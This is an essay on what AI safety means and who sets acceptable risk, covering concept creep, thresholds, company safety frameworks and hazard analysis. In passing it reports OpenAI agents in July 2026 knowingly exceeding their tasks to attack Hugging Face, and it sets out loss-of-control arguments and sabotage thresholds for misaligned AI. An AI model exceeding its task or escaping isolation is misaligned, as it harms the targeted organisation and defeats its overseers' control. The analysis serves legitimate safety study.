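|---|---|---|
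| AI | Mostly deep learning, whose developers can't fully specify the task or explain the outputs | Nobody can list every question the chatbot should answer |
| Use | The system in its technical, physical and social setting | A clinic short of staff relies on it too much |
| Causation | Direct or indirect, from the collection of data to the user's response | A doctor makes the final decision but follows its bad advice |
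| Harm | Physical and psychological harm, and also social harms such as bias | A wrong dose, or worse advice for one ethnic group |
| Risk | Likelihood times severity, estimated by people who know only part of what they need | Nobody knows how frightened patients will phrase their questions |
| Unacceptable | Unacceptable to particular people, given the benefits and other risks | A patient with no doctor nearby may accept more risk |
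| Freedom | A degree of confidence, since certainty is rarely possible | A safety case sets out the evidence and assumptions |

The first four words of the definition come from ISO/IEC in 1999, but the entry for harm is newer and less settled. Habli wants AI safety to consider everything from social bias to physical accidents, while keeping the specialist methods that engineers developed for controlling physical harm. That leaves it unclear whether a biased hiring tool is unsafe or has a different kind of fault that safety engineers should also consider.

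The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its glossary defines the safety of an AI system as its "being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". So it counts the poisoner's chatbot as a safety problem. It sets no level of acceptable risk and doesn't mention severity. Read literally, a system with a 1 percent chance of killing a million people is safe, because it is unlikely to cause harm, while one that slightly upsets most of its users is not. (Bengio and colleagues surely don't intend this, since they define risk by both probability and severity.)

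Some harms also involve neither misuse nor malfunction. The glossary describes a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. The computer at the English chemical reactor operated as intended, and nobody misused it. Job losses can also fall outside both categories. If an AI system does an accountant's work perfectly and the accountant is dismissed, nothing has malfunctioned. Yet Bengio and colleagues devote a chapter to labour markets, under a third heading, systemic risks.

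### Widening in two directions

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam described how words for harm tend to expand in meaning, which he called "concept creep". In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" to mean children intentionally and repeatedly hurting someone weaker. The word later came to cover new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and milder acts, such as unintentional or one-off ones.

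Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" has expanded in discussions of AI. It has spread outwards to systemic injustice, such as algorithmic discrimination and the erosion of democracy, and to human extinction. It has also spread downwards from trauma to anxiety, loneliness and low mood. They attribute much of this to the technology. An older control system ran on fixed rules in one plant, but a chatbot can adapt what it writes to one person's weaknesses and talk to millions of people at once. The downward spread also reflects concern for particular groups, since a conversation that merely annoys most users might badly affect a depressed teenager.

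Extinction fits this account less well than injustice does. Deaths were on the engineers' list from the start, so extinction seems to differ mainly in the number of deaths and how they might come about. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes humanity losing control of its own future, which is a different kind of loss from physical harm.

They don't say whether the expansion is good overall. One benefit they see is that analysts look at more of what a system does, including how one risk makes another worse. Another is that developers who write safety cases now have to state which harms they considered and why. But researchers now quarrel over what belongs in the field. After the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that governments had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti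 asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers.

The expansion may be greater in policy documents than in research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that only 28 of 2,182 AI safety papers (1.3 percent) dealt with catastrophic risk and that none named Black communities. Research on racial harms was mostly labeled as ethics. About 37 percent of the safety papers identified no harm, and abstracts tended to describe what a model does, such as complying with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats its safeguards), without saying who is harmed. These counts probably understate researchers' interest in catastrophe, because someone who studies jailbreaks out of fear of bioterrorism may not mention that fear in the abstract. But they make it hard to argue that either injustice or extinction has become the main focus of the field's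 daily work.

Some lists have also become narrower. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. The Indian risk taxonomy *Astra* (2026) has 37 classes of risk but excludes existential and catastrophic ones as speculative in India's current circumstances. Google DeepMind's work on "severe harm" has nearly the opposite scope. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) quotes the company as excluding any harm that happens regularly, such as a fatal crash of a self-driving car, and including the destruction of humanity. DeepMind was setting the scope of one research programme, not defining safety as a whole. Even so, a company and a regulator could both report that they had assessed the harms from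 an AI system when they had not assessed any of the same harms.

### Psychological harm without injustice

*Risk of What?*, by Fearnley, Habli and colleagues, proposes a compromise that would add psychological harm to the engineers' list and leave systemic harms to ethical AI, a separate and broader field.

Several kinds of evidence indicate that AI can hurt people psychologically. Campaigners at the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested popular chatbots with prompts containing terms such as "thinspiration", and 23 percent of the responses promoted eating disorders. In a 2024 lawsuit, a mother alleged that a Character.ai chatbot contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, which the company denied. Researchers studying an AI system that handles routine phone consultations for British hospitals warned that clinicians could burn out faster if they were left with only the difficult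 cases. None of this shows how common such harm is, but an engineer can list a loss as long as there is a plausible way for it to happen.

Fearnley and colleagues also point to social media, where lawmakers have already made this change. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological".

They count even passing frustration and sadness as psychological harm. This does not by itself make every chatbot unsafe, because under their definition a system is unsafe only if the *risk* of harm is unacceptable. Frustration can be listed as a loss with a high limit on the acceptable risk, just as a slight injury can.

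They draw a bow-tie diagram, a common tool of hazard analysis, to show that existing methods could cope. The unwanted event, here a chatbot producing abusive text, goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers go in between, such as more testing with hostile prompts before the event and limits on a user's interactions after it.

The method requires a central event, and some emotional harms don't have one. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, want safety frameworks to cover cumulative effects on people's relationships and sense of identity. For example, someone who gradually stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company may never have a conversation that an analyst would call unsafe.

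The case against including systemic harms rests on similar difficulties. Fearnley and colleagues argue that such harms are indirect and slow, depend on politics and culture, and can't be found by testing a model's outputs. This is convincing for the erosion of democracy but less so for discrimination, which analysts can often measure by comparing results between groups. One example is the American model that underestimated how ill Black patients were. This was unjust, and it also meant that sick people could miss out on care, so even an engineer who counted only physical harm would have had to deal with it.

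### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for counting everything

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reject compromises of this kind. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), they argue that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception and compare it with two narrower views of the field, one that it deals with catastrophes from future systems and the other that it is a branch of safety engineering.

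They judge each idea by whether it explains what AI safety research has in common and whether it would help reduce harm. They think the catastrophic conception fails the first test because most technical work, such as making models resist hostile inputs, has no special connection to catastrophe. A model produces both hate speech and instructions for bombs because its training data contained both. Many feared catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar harms. Permanent political disempowerment, for instance, could grow out of the damage to elections that other researchers already study.

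Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the engineering conception of safety excludes too much. Philosophers have asked whether agents with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire power, and some AI safety researchers have proposed licences for large models. Both kinds of work aim to prevent harm, but neither uses engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that traditional safety engineering has dealt with nothing comparable to an autonomous AI agent that causes harm while pursuing its own goals.

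Their conception of safety still leaves some things out. Whether a court has the right to let an algorithm decide a case is a question of legitimacy that remains even if the algorithm harms nobody. Getting justice for people whom AI has already harmed and using AI to improve people's lives are also aims separate from safety.

| Proposal | Counts as safety | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional engineering | Death, injury, severe psychological damage, damage to property and the environment | Milder distress, injustice |
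| Fearnley and colleagues | Physical and psychological harm | Systemic harm |
| *Astra* | 37 classes of risk in Indian public systems | Existential and catastrophic risk |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Every harm from AI | Legitimacy, justice after the fact, benefits |

### Does a list of everything set any priorities?

Tasioulas's complaint applies most clearly to the Safety Conception. If bias, lost privacy and extinction are all safety problems, the word "safety" doesn't help a research funder or regulator choose between them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that funders should choose by how much harm each project is likely to prevent. Work on catastrophes would then get priority only if it were likely to prevent more harm than other work, and they suspect it wouldn't be.

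This can work when people agree on how to compare the harms. In the British example of the chemical plant, the regulator valued a death at £1,336,800 and a slight injury at £300, so about 4,456 slight injuries count as much as one death. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and causes one in 1,000 of them distress about as bad as a slight injury. The total is

100,000 × £300 = £30 million,

which is equivalent to about 22 deaths. An analyst who used these values would rank the distress above a fault in the same chatbot that killed ten people. Many would object to that ranking, but they could at least see what produced it and argue for different values.

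There are no agreed values for the harm done by discrimination or a weakened democracy. Without them, nobody can calculate which measures would prevent the most harm, so whoever controls the budget will decide the priorities.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also set up their comparison in a way that favours their own view. They imagine one research community that chooses projects purely by expected harm reduction and two others that do so under a restriction, and conclude that the first would do better. Real communities can't choose projects that well, and specialists who know one kind of harm thoroughly might prevent more of it than a field responsible for every kind. This is presumably why the United States has separate agencies for workplace safety and employment discrimination.

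Each side also says the other makes it easier for companies to mislead the public. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that a developer could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules on present harms. Fearnley and Habli cite the danger that, if safety is not clearly separated from other good qualities, a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one.

Much of the dispute goes away when defining a research field is distinguished from claiming that a particular system is safe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define which *research* counts as AI safety, and a broad definition causes few problems for that purpose. But an engineer who declares a chatbot safe needs a list of specific losses with a limit for each. The engineer can leave some harms to other assessors if the claim is explicitly limited in that way.

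### Extinction

Kroll and colleagues reject questions about AI as a disaster in itself or about hypothetical future inventions. They think those who ask them ignore what safety science has learned from real accidents and draw attention away from how risk arises when people, software and organisations interact in a particular place. Habli also complains of an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats" and of present dangers being deliberately played down.

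People who worry that AI could cause human extinction can use engineering practice to argue that extinction counts as a safety loss. Engineers doing hazard analysis routinely consider the worst credible outcome, even if it has never happened. Nuclear plant designers, for example, considered meltdowns before one had occurred. Kroll and colleagues themselves warn that organisations often assume a failure is improbable and then ignore it, and that a real system may behave in ways its designers didn't imagine. Both warnings are good reasons to keep an unprecedented loss on the list.

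The disagreement is then mostly about the word "credible". The argument for concern is that developers are building agents that pursue long-term goals with little supervision, that training can give them goals nobody intended, and that resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents knowingly went beyond their tasks to attack Hugging Face, which weakens the objection that such fears have no connection with real systems. The attack was very far from killing everyone, but it involved real agents, a real organisation's mistakes and a failure of isolation, and Kroll and colleagues want people to study cases of this kind.

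The critics have a better point about arithmetic. If extinction has a probability of one in a million per year, the expected toll is

8 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 deaths a year.

If the probability that AI kills all eight billion people is one in 10,000, the expected number of deaths is 800,000. If it is one in a billion, the expected number is eight. No test could tell these probabilities apart, yet choosing one over the other could decide whether extinction outweighs every other harm on the list or hardly matters. This is a reason to list extinction as a safety loss but leave it out of the sum of expected harms. Koopman and Widen's approach to driverless cars would allow this, since each constraint has its own test and a small risk of extinction wouldn't cancel out the evidence on other harms.

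### Safety and alignment

AI researchers often use "safety" for alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values or intentions. Khlaaf considers this a serious confusion. In engineering, what people want a system to do is a requirement, and safety concerns the harm that can follow even when the system meets it. For example, a driverless car might be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply. A car that always reached its lane by forcing others to brake sharply would meet the first requirement but not the second. Khlaaf thinks that equating alignment with safety lets developers avoid responsibility for safety by showing that a system does what they intended.

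Defenders of alignment can reply that they mean something broader. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a tendency to act against human intentions, values or norms, where the humans can be society as a whole. By that definition, a car that cuts off other drivers at junctions would be misaligned, because it acts against society's values.

Khlaaf anticipated this reply and answered that good intentions don't remove the need for risk assessment, because systems with well-meant specifications still do harm in ways their designers didn't explore. That seems right even on the broad definition. A model with the goal of helping a patient can misread a label and recommend a fatal dose, so an aligned model can still be unsafe. Conversely, a model with bad goals might do no harm if it has no access to anything important. Misalignment is better treated as a possible source of hazards, and for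 an autonomous agent it could be the main one. Khlaaf therefore goes too far in denying that alignment is part of safety at all.

### Safety and security

Engineers commonly separate safety from security either by intent or by the direction of harm. Habli uses intent, classing unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) similarly limits safety to "unintended harmful outcomes". Khlaaf uses direction, so that safety means protecting the surroundings from the system and security means protecting the system from its surroundings. If someone deliberately misuses an AI system to harm others, the harm is a security event by the first test but a safety loss by the second.

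| Case | Test of intent | Test of direction | Glossary of the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot recommends a fatal dose by mistake | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| A poisoner gets working instructions from a chatbot | Security | Safety | Safety |
| Thieves copy a model's weights | Security | Security | Security |
| An attacker alters a car's software and it hits a pedestrian | Security | Both | Both |

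Chinese has a single common word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), argues that this causes practical problems. Suppose engineers claim in a safety case that a self-driving car has protection against every hazard they identified. An attacker could get past the check on software updates and change how readily the car reacts to what it detects. This security threat would also defeat the safety claim. If the review documents call it an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards was complete, and not for evidence that the update check works. The term "safety-security co-assurance" is also hard to translate, since it comes out as something like "safety-safety co-assurance".

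Zhao proposes using a different word, *anbao*, for security in new papers and textbooks, while laws and standards keep their official names. The strongest objection, as Zhao concedes, is that the old usage is already fixed in those laws and standards. Zhao supports the proposal with reasoning and examples but offers no study of how often reviewers are misled.

English has separate words for safety and security, but English speakers still disagree about which one covers misuse. In February 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, with criminal misuse as part of its core mission. Its staff also help run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, whose glossary puts malicious misuse under safety.

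## Who sets the threshold for general-purpose AI, and where?

Once people agree that a loss counts, someone has to decide how much risk of it is acceptable. Regulators publish figures for acceptable risk from aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works. For general-purpose AI, the companies that build the models mostly decide this themselves, and they seldom express it as a probability of death. Instead, they publish lists of dangerous abilities and describe the extra safeguards a model with those abilities would need.

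### From risk to capability

The most direct way to draw the line is a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare it with the alternatives. Suppose a company will accept at most 10 extra deaths a year, on average, from terrorists who use its chatbot to make a biological weapon. Its analysts estimate that 20 groups try each year and that a successful attack kills 1,000 people. They think 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds without the chatbot and 3 in 1,000 succeed with it. The chatbot then adds

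20 attempts × (3/1,000 − 1/1,000) × 1,000 deaths = 40 deaths a year,

which is four times the limit. Safeguards that kept three-quarters of the groups from getting any help would bring the figure down to 10.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers specified safeguards or a halt. The same company could find one by working backwards from its limit. If the limit is ten deaths a year, the success rate can rise by at most 10 ÷ (20 × 1,000), or 1 in 2,000. Suppose trials with a harmless stand-in for the weapon suggest that beginners' chances rise by about this much once a model can get them through six of ten laboratory steps. The company then sets the threshold at six steps. From then on, it only has to test what each new model can do. It can use ordinary safeguards for a model that gets beginners through four steps, but it needs stronger ones for a model that gets them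 through seven.

The test is easier to repeat than the risk estimate, but any error in the estimate carries over into the threshold. If 200 groups a year were trying instead of 20, a model at the threshold would add 100 deaths a year instead of 10, and its test score would be the same.

Regulators have also set thresholds for the amount of computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can easily measure the amount of computing and forecast it early, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do and a worse one to how much harm it will cause. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out the models that need a closer look.

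### Why start from risk?

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

One of their reasons is that a capability matters only because of the harm it could lead to. When they wrote, companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. That can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model can't get access to it. Capability thresholds for different dangers can also imply very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. A company might demand stronger safeguards at 5 expected deaths a year from cyberattacks but only at 500 from biological weapons. With a risk threshold, it can measure both risks in the same unit.

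Timing matters too. A company that has just finished an expensive model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. If it has already written down a limit, it will find this harder. But it can still produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack to a separate assessor, so that nobody estimating one stage controls the final figure. This helps against a single biased assessor, but less if they all lean the same way. If five assessors each shade their estimate down by a fifth, the product is

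0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

so the company reports a third of the risk.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, so analysts depend on risk models and expert opinion. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their AI models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company whose estimate exceeded the threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This seems sensible, though it leaves room for the motivated reasoning that thresholds were meant to prevent.

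A threshold must also specify which harms it covers and over what period. American regulators used to limit the risk from each of three dangers in a rocket launch to 30 in a million, and later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk barely changed, but someone who didn't know that the new limit covered all three dangers would think the rules had become about three times looser. For AI, a limit on harm within 12 months would not cover a weapon that takes three years to build.

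### When each release becomes the next baseline

The 40 deaths in the example are marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline. The analysts subtracted the attacks that would have succeeded anyway. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the right approach when AI worsens an existing danger, as long as the company reports the increase in absolute terms. (They note that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks.)

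The problem is choosing the baseline, which could be a world without AI models, a world with competitors' models, or a world that also includes the company's own earlier models. Suppose attacks would kill 100 people a year without any models, and companies may release a model if it adds no more than 5 deaths a year to the current total. Each new model adds 4.

| Release | Expected deaths per year | Added to the world just before it | Added to a world without the models |
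|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | | |
| First | 104 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 108 | 4 | 8 |
| Fifth | 120 | 4 | 20 |
| Tenth | 140 | 4 | 40 |

Every release passes, but after ten the total added risk is eight times the limit. The second release would have failed if the baseline had stayed fixed at a world without the models.

Simultaneous releases cause a different problem. Suppose two companies are about to release equally dangerous models, and an attacker needs only one. Either model alone would add 40 deaths a year, and so would both together. If only one company holds back, it saves nobody, because attackers will use the other model. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

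Marginal risk is still useful for some decisions. If dangerous instructions are already freely available and nobody can withdraw them, a company that withholds the same instructions achieves little. But marginal risk becomes misleading when companies use it to judge whether the total risk is acceptable.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 for a reason much like the two-company problem. Its first policy, from 2023, set out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and the company committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe.

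The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has four capability thresholds.

| Threshold | What the AI can do | What developers should argue convincingly |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
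| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | The same for well-funded groups |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | The AI won't do this |
| Automated research | Replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Neither users, insiders nor the AI itself will become a serious source of catastrophe |

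The last column lists recommendations for the industry. Anthropic expects to meet some of them but says it can't commit to following them all unilaterally. It also sets no numerical limit on risk. In the biological weapon example, the chatbot raised the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. One reader might call this a significant increase because the rate tripled, and another might disagree because 997 attempts in 1,000 still fail.

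Anthropic does put a number on its threshold for automated research, counting progress as dramatically faster if its pace doubles, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The doubling must also plausibly be due to AI's contribution to research.

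Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. Under the July version, a model doesn't cross the threshold by keeping progress steady when progress would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, not steady progress. The argument is reasonable, but it shows how much depends on definitions that the company can change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

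The same two officials decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model can go ahead, and they must explain whether the model's benefits justify its risks. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must also approve it, and Anthropic must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. These rules make it harder for the company to justify a risk by pointing to its competitors, but everyone who must approve the decision is part of Anthropic's own governance.

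Some of Anthropic's commitments still depend on its competitors. If it has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A company should not keep a promise that makes the world less safe, but people most need safety promises when competition is intense, and a promise that lapses then does not protect them.

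In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also based their limits on capabilities. OpenAI called its limits "risk thresholds" but didn't define them by the probability and severity of harm. Google had promised in 2018 to proceed with a risky application only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues consider this promise a very vague risk threshold.

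### Grading twelve frameworks

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

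| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of each |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition, numerical or not. Most also scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. Several measured their risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues think this could let standards weaken across the industry over time, as in the example with ten releases.

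These percentages measure what the companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. A commitment earned credit for existing, even if it was poor. The scoring was partly subjective, though the evaluators published their reasons for all 780 scores so that others could check them. They took their standard from earlier work led by one of the evaluators, Siméon Campos, and a different standard could have produced different scores. Anthropic's 34 percent is for its policy before the 2026 rewrite.

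Even so, a change in scoring seems unlikely to give the companies good marks on risk tolerance, because an outsider can't check whether a company stayed within its limit if the company never disclosed it.

### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

Legislators have begun to build on these frameworks. The EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk took effect in August 2025. A company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets set criteria. In California, SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and they face fines of up to $1 million each time they violate them. What counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

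Legally enforceable promises are worth more than voluntary ones, but fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. A company that says it "may consider" a pause can hardly violate its framework by continuing development.

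### Has the industry taken a public decision?

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies and organisations focused on AI safety have taken over a life-and-death decision that belongs to democratic institutions. They contrast this with Starr, who worked on nuclear risk during the Cold War arms race but still expected society to decide how much risk to accept. In their view, AI companies use a supposed race with China to justify lower safety and security standards, especially in military systems. They also reject average human performance as a threshold for such systems, because AI fails differently from people and less predictably.

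Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, appeals to a race in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay about slowing down AI development. He argues against stopping altogether partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Khlaaf and West consider such claims unsubstantiated. If they are right, much of the case for accepting extra risk disappears, as does part of the case for judging each company by its marginal risk.

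Companies and researchers have better replies that don't depend on China. Engineers use accident records to help set limits for aircraft, but almost no comparable record exists for AI. In June 2026, Amodei also argued that a law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have been ineffective, because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them.

There is also no obvious figure to borrow from other industries. Many regulators use the same limit of one in a million per year for an individual's risk of death. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency varied 100,000-fold by industry and country, from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion.

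These replies explain why companies acted before regulators did, but they are weaker as reasons for companies to keep the decision. Uncertainty about a risk doesn't make the company that profits from it the right judge. Koessler and colleagues take the difficulties seriously but still call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". They point out that society already implicitly accepts some level of risk whenever a company releases a model, so a public debate about that level wouldn't add a new decision.

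Khlaaf and West propose holding AI to the limits established for other dangerous technology. This works best where AI does a job that already has such limits. If a model helps control a reactor, the reactor's limits should apply to it. But no established limit covers a chatbot that helps strangers on another continent build a weapon.

### Three in a million

A former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil has compared AI with the limits used in oil refining. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, the engineer estimates very roughly that a well-run American refinery accepts, from any single source, at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns against building superhuman AI, but it published the essay as the engineer's own opinion.)

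The essay also describes a decision made during the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Some of the scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Before they had calculated the probability, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if it was higher than 3 in a million. For AI, the engineer uses a 2023 survey of experts, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. The lower estimate is about 17,000 times Compton's limit.

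The engineer admits that the comparison is rough. The survey figure covers a whole field over an unstated period rather than one project in one year, and the comparison ignores the benefits of AI. Compton's colleagues also understood the physics well enough to calculate the answer, whereas the survey collected opinions. Even if the estimate were 1,000 times too high, though, the risk would still be 17 times Compton's limit. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence and a huge investment in alignment research would together cut the risk by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which would still leave it above 3 in a million.

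Compton's limit is hard to derive from probability times severity. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a 3 in a million chance of killing them all comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed roughly 27,000 people a day, so by that arithmetic the risk would have been worth taking if the bomb shortened the war by more than about six hours. By the same method, an AI company could justify a 1 in 8,000 risk of extinction every year if its models saved a million lives a year. That risk is about 40 times Compton's limit, and many people would refuse the trade.

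Expected deaths are a better guide for infusion pumps than for human extinction. Hospitals give millions of infusions, so good and bad years average out, and engineers can improve the pump after a death. Nobody would be left after an extinction to learn from it or enjoy the benefits that were supposed to outweigh it. The calculation also counts only people alive today. Someone who includes future generations would set a far lower limit, but how much lower depends on how many people would otherwise have lived, which nobody knows.

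Amodei objects to thinking of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern it. The engineer could accept this and still ask how much risk remains after that care is taken. Refineries routinely estimate this residual risk for the people who have to approve it. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates in its headings the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and the presence of severe unknown misalignment throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely". A reader can't compare "very unlikely" with Compton's limit without knowing whether it means 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

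### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

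The delay is good evidence that a company can restrain itself at some cost. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had completed the largest initial public offering on record less than two weeks before the announcement. It therefore now has public shareholders to answer to as well. But Anthropic alone raised the standard, judged that it fell short and chose how long to wait, and a competitor with the same weaknesses had no duty to delay its own training.

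Amodei doesn't defend this arrangement as permanent. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving the government the power to stop, or at least discourage, companies from releasing models with a significant risk of catastrophe. The detailed proposal from Anthropic (2026) would make developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks and answer to an agency that could act on the results. According to Ortutay, Amodei went further in the November essay and proposed blocking even the training of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The company thus agrees with Khlaaf and West that it shouldn't make the final decision, though it wants a say in how the law is written.

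Under a law of this kind, the government, rather than the company, would decide whether to stop a model, but legislators would still have to choose the capability thresholds. If they copied the thresholds companies already use, they would also adopt the companies' unstated judgements about how much risk is acceptable.

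## Can anyone show that an AI system is safe?

Once a safety threshold is set, someone has to show that the system stays below it. Engineers usually do this in two stages. First they work out how the system could cause a loss and design controls against it. Then they argue from evidence that the controls are good enough. AI researchers have begun to borrow methods for both stages. These methods work fairly well for an AI system that does one job and has a simple device to limit the damage. For general-purpose models with much more dangerous abilities, even people who recommend the methods say that nobody yet knows how to make a reliable safety argument.

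### A pump with an AI dose adviser

Suppose a hospital adds an AI dose adviser to its infusion pumps. The adviser uses the patient's records and blood tests to recommend a flow rate. A nurse then accepts or changes the rate and programs the pump. STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, examines such a system in four steps.

The analyst first lists losses and the hazards that could lead to them. The main loss is a patient's death or injury. One hazard is that the drug flows faster than is safe for this patient, and another is that it flows more slowly than the patient needs. The analyst then rewrites each hazard as a safety constraint that forbids it, such as "the drug must not flow faster than is safe for this patient".

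The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back.

| Controller | Controls | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Adviser | Trains and updates the model | Error reports from hospitals |
| Hospital managers | Nurses | Decide when a nurse may overrule the adviser | Incident reports |
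| Adviser | Nurse's choice of rate | Recommends a rate | Blood tests, patient's records |
| Nurse | Pump | Sets, changes or stops the flow | Alarms, patient's condition |

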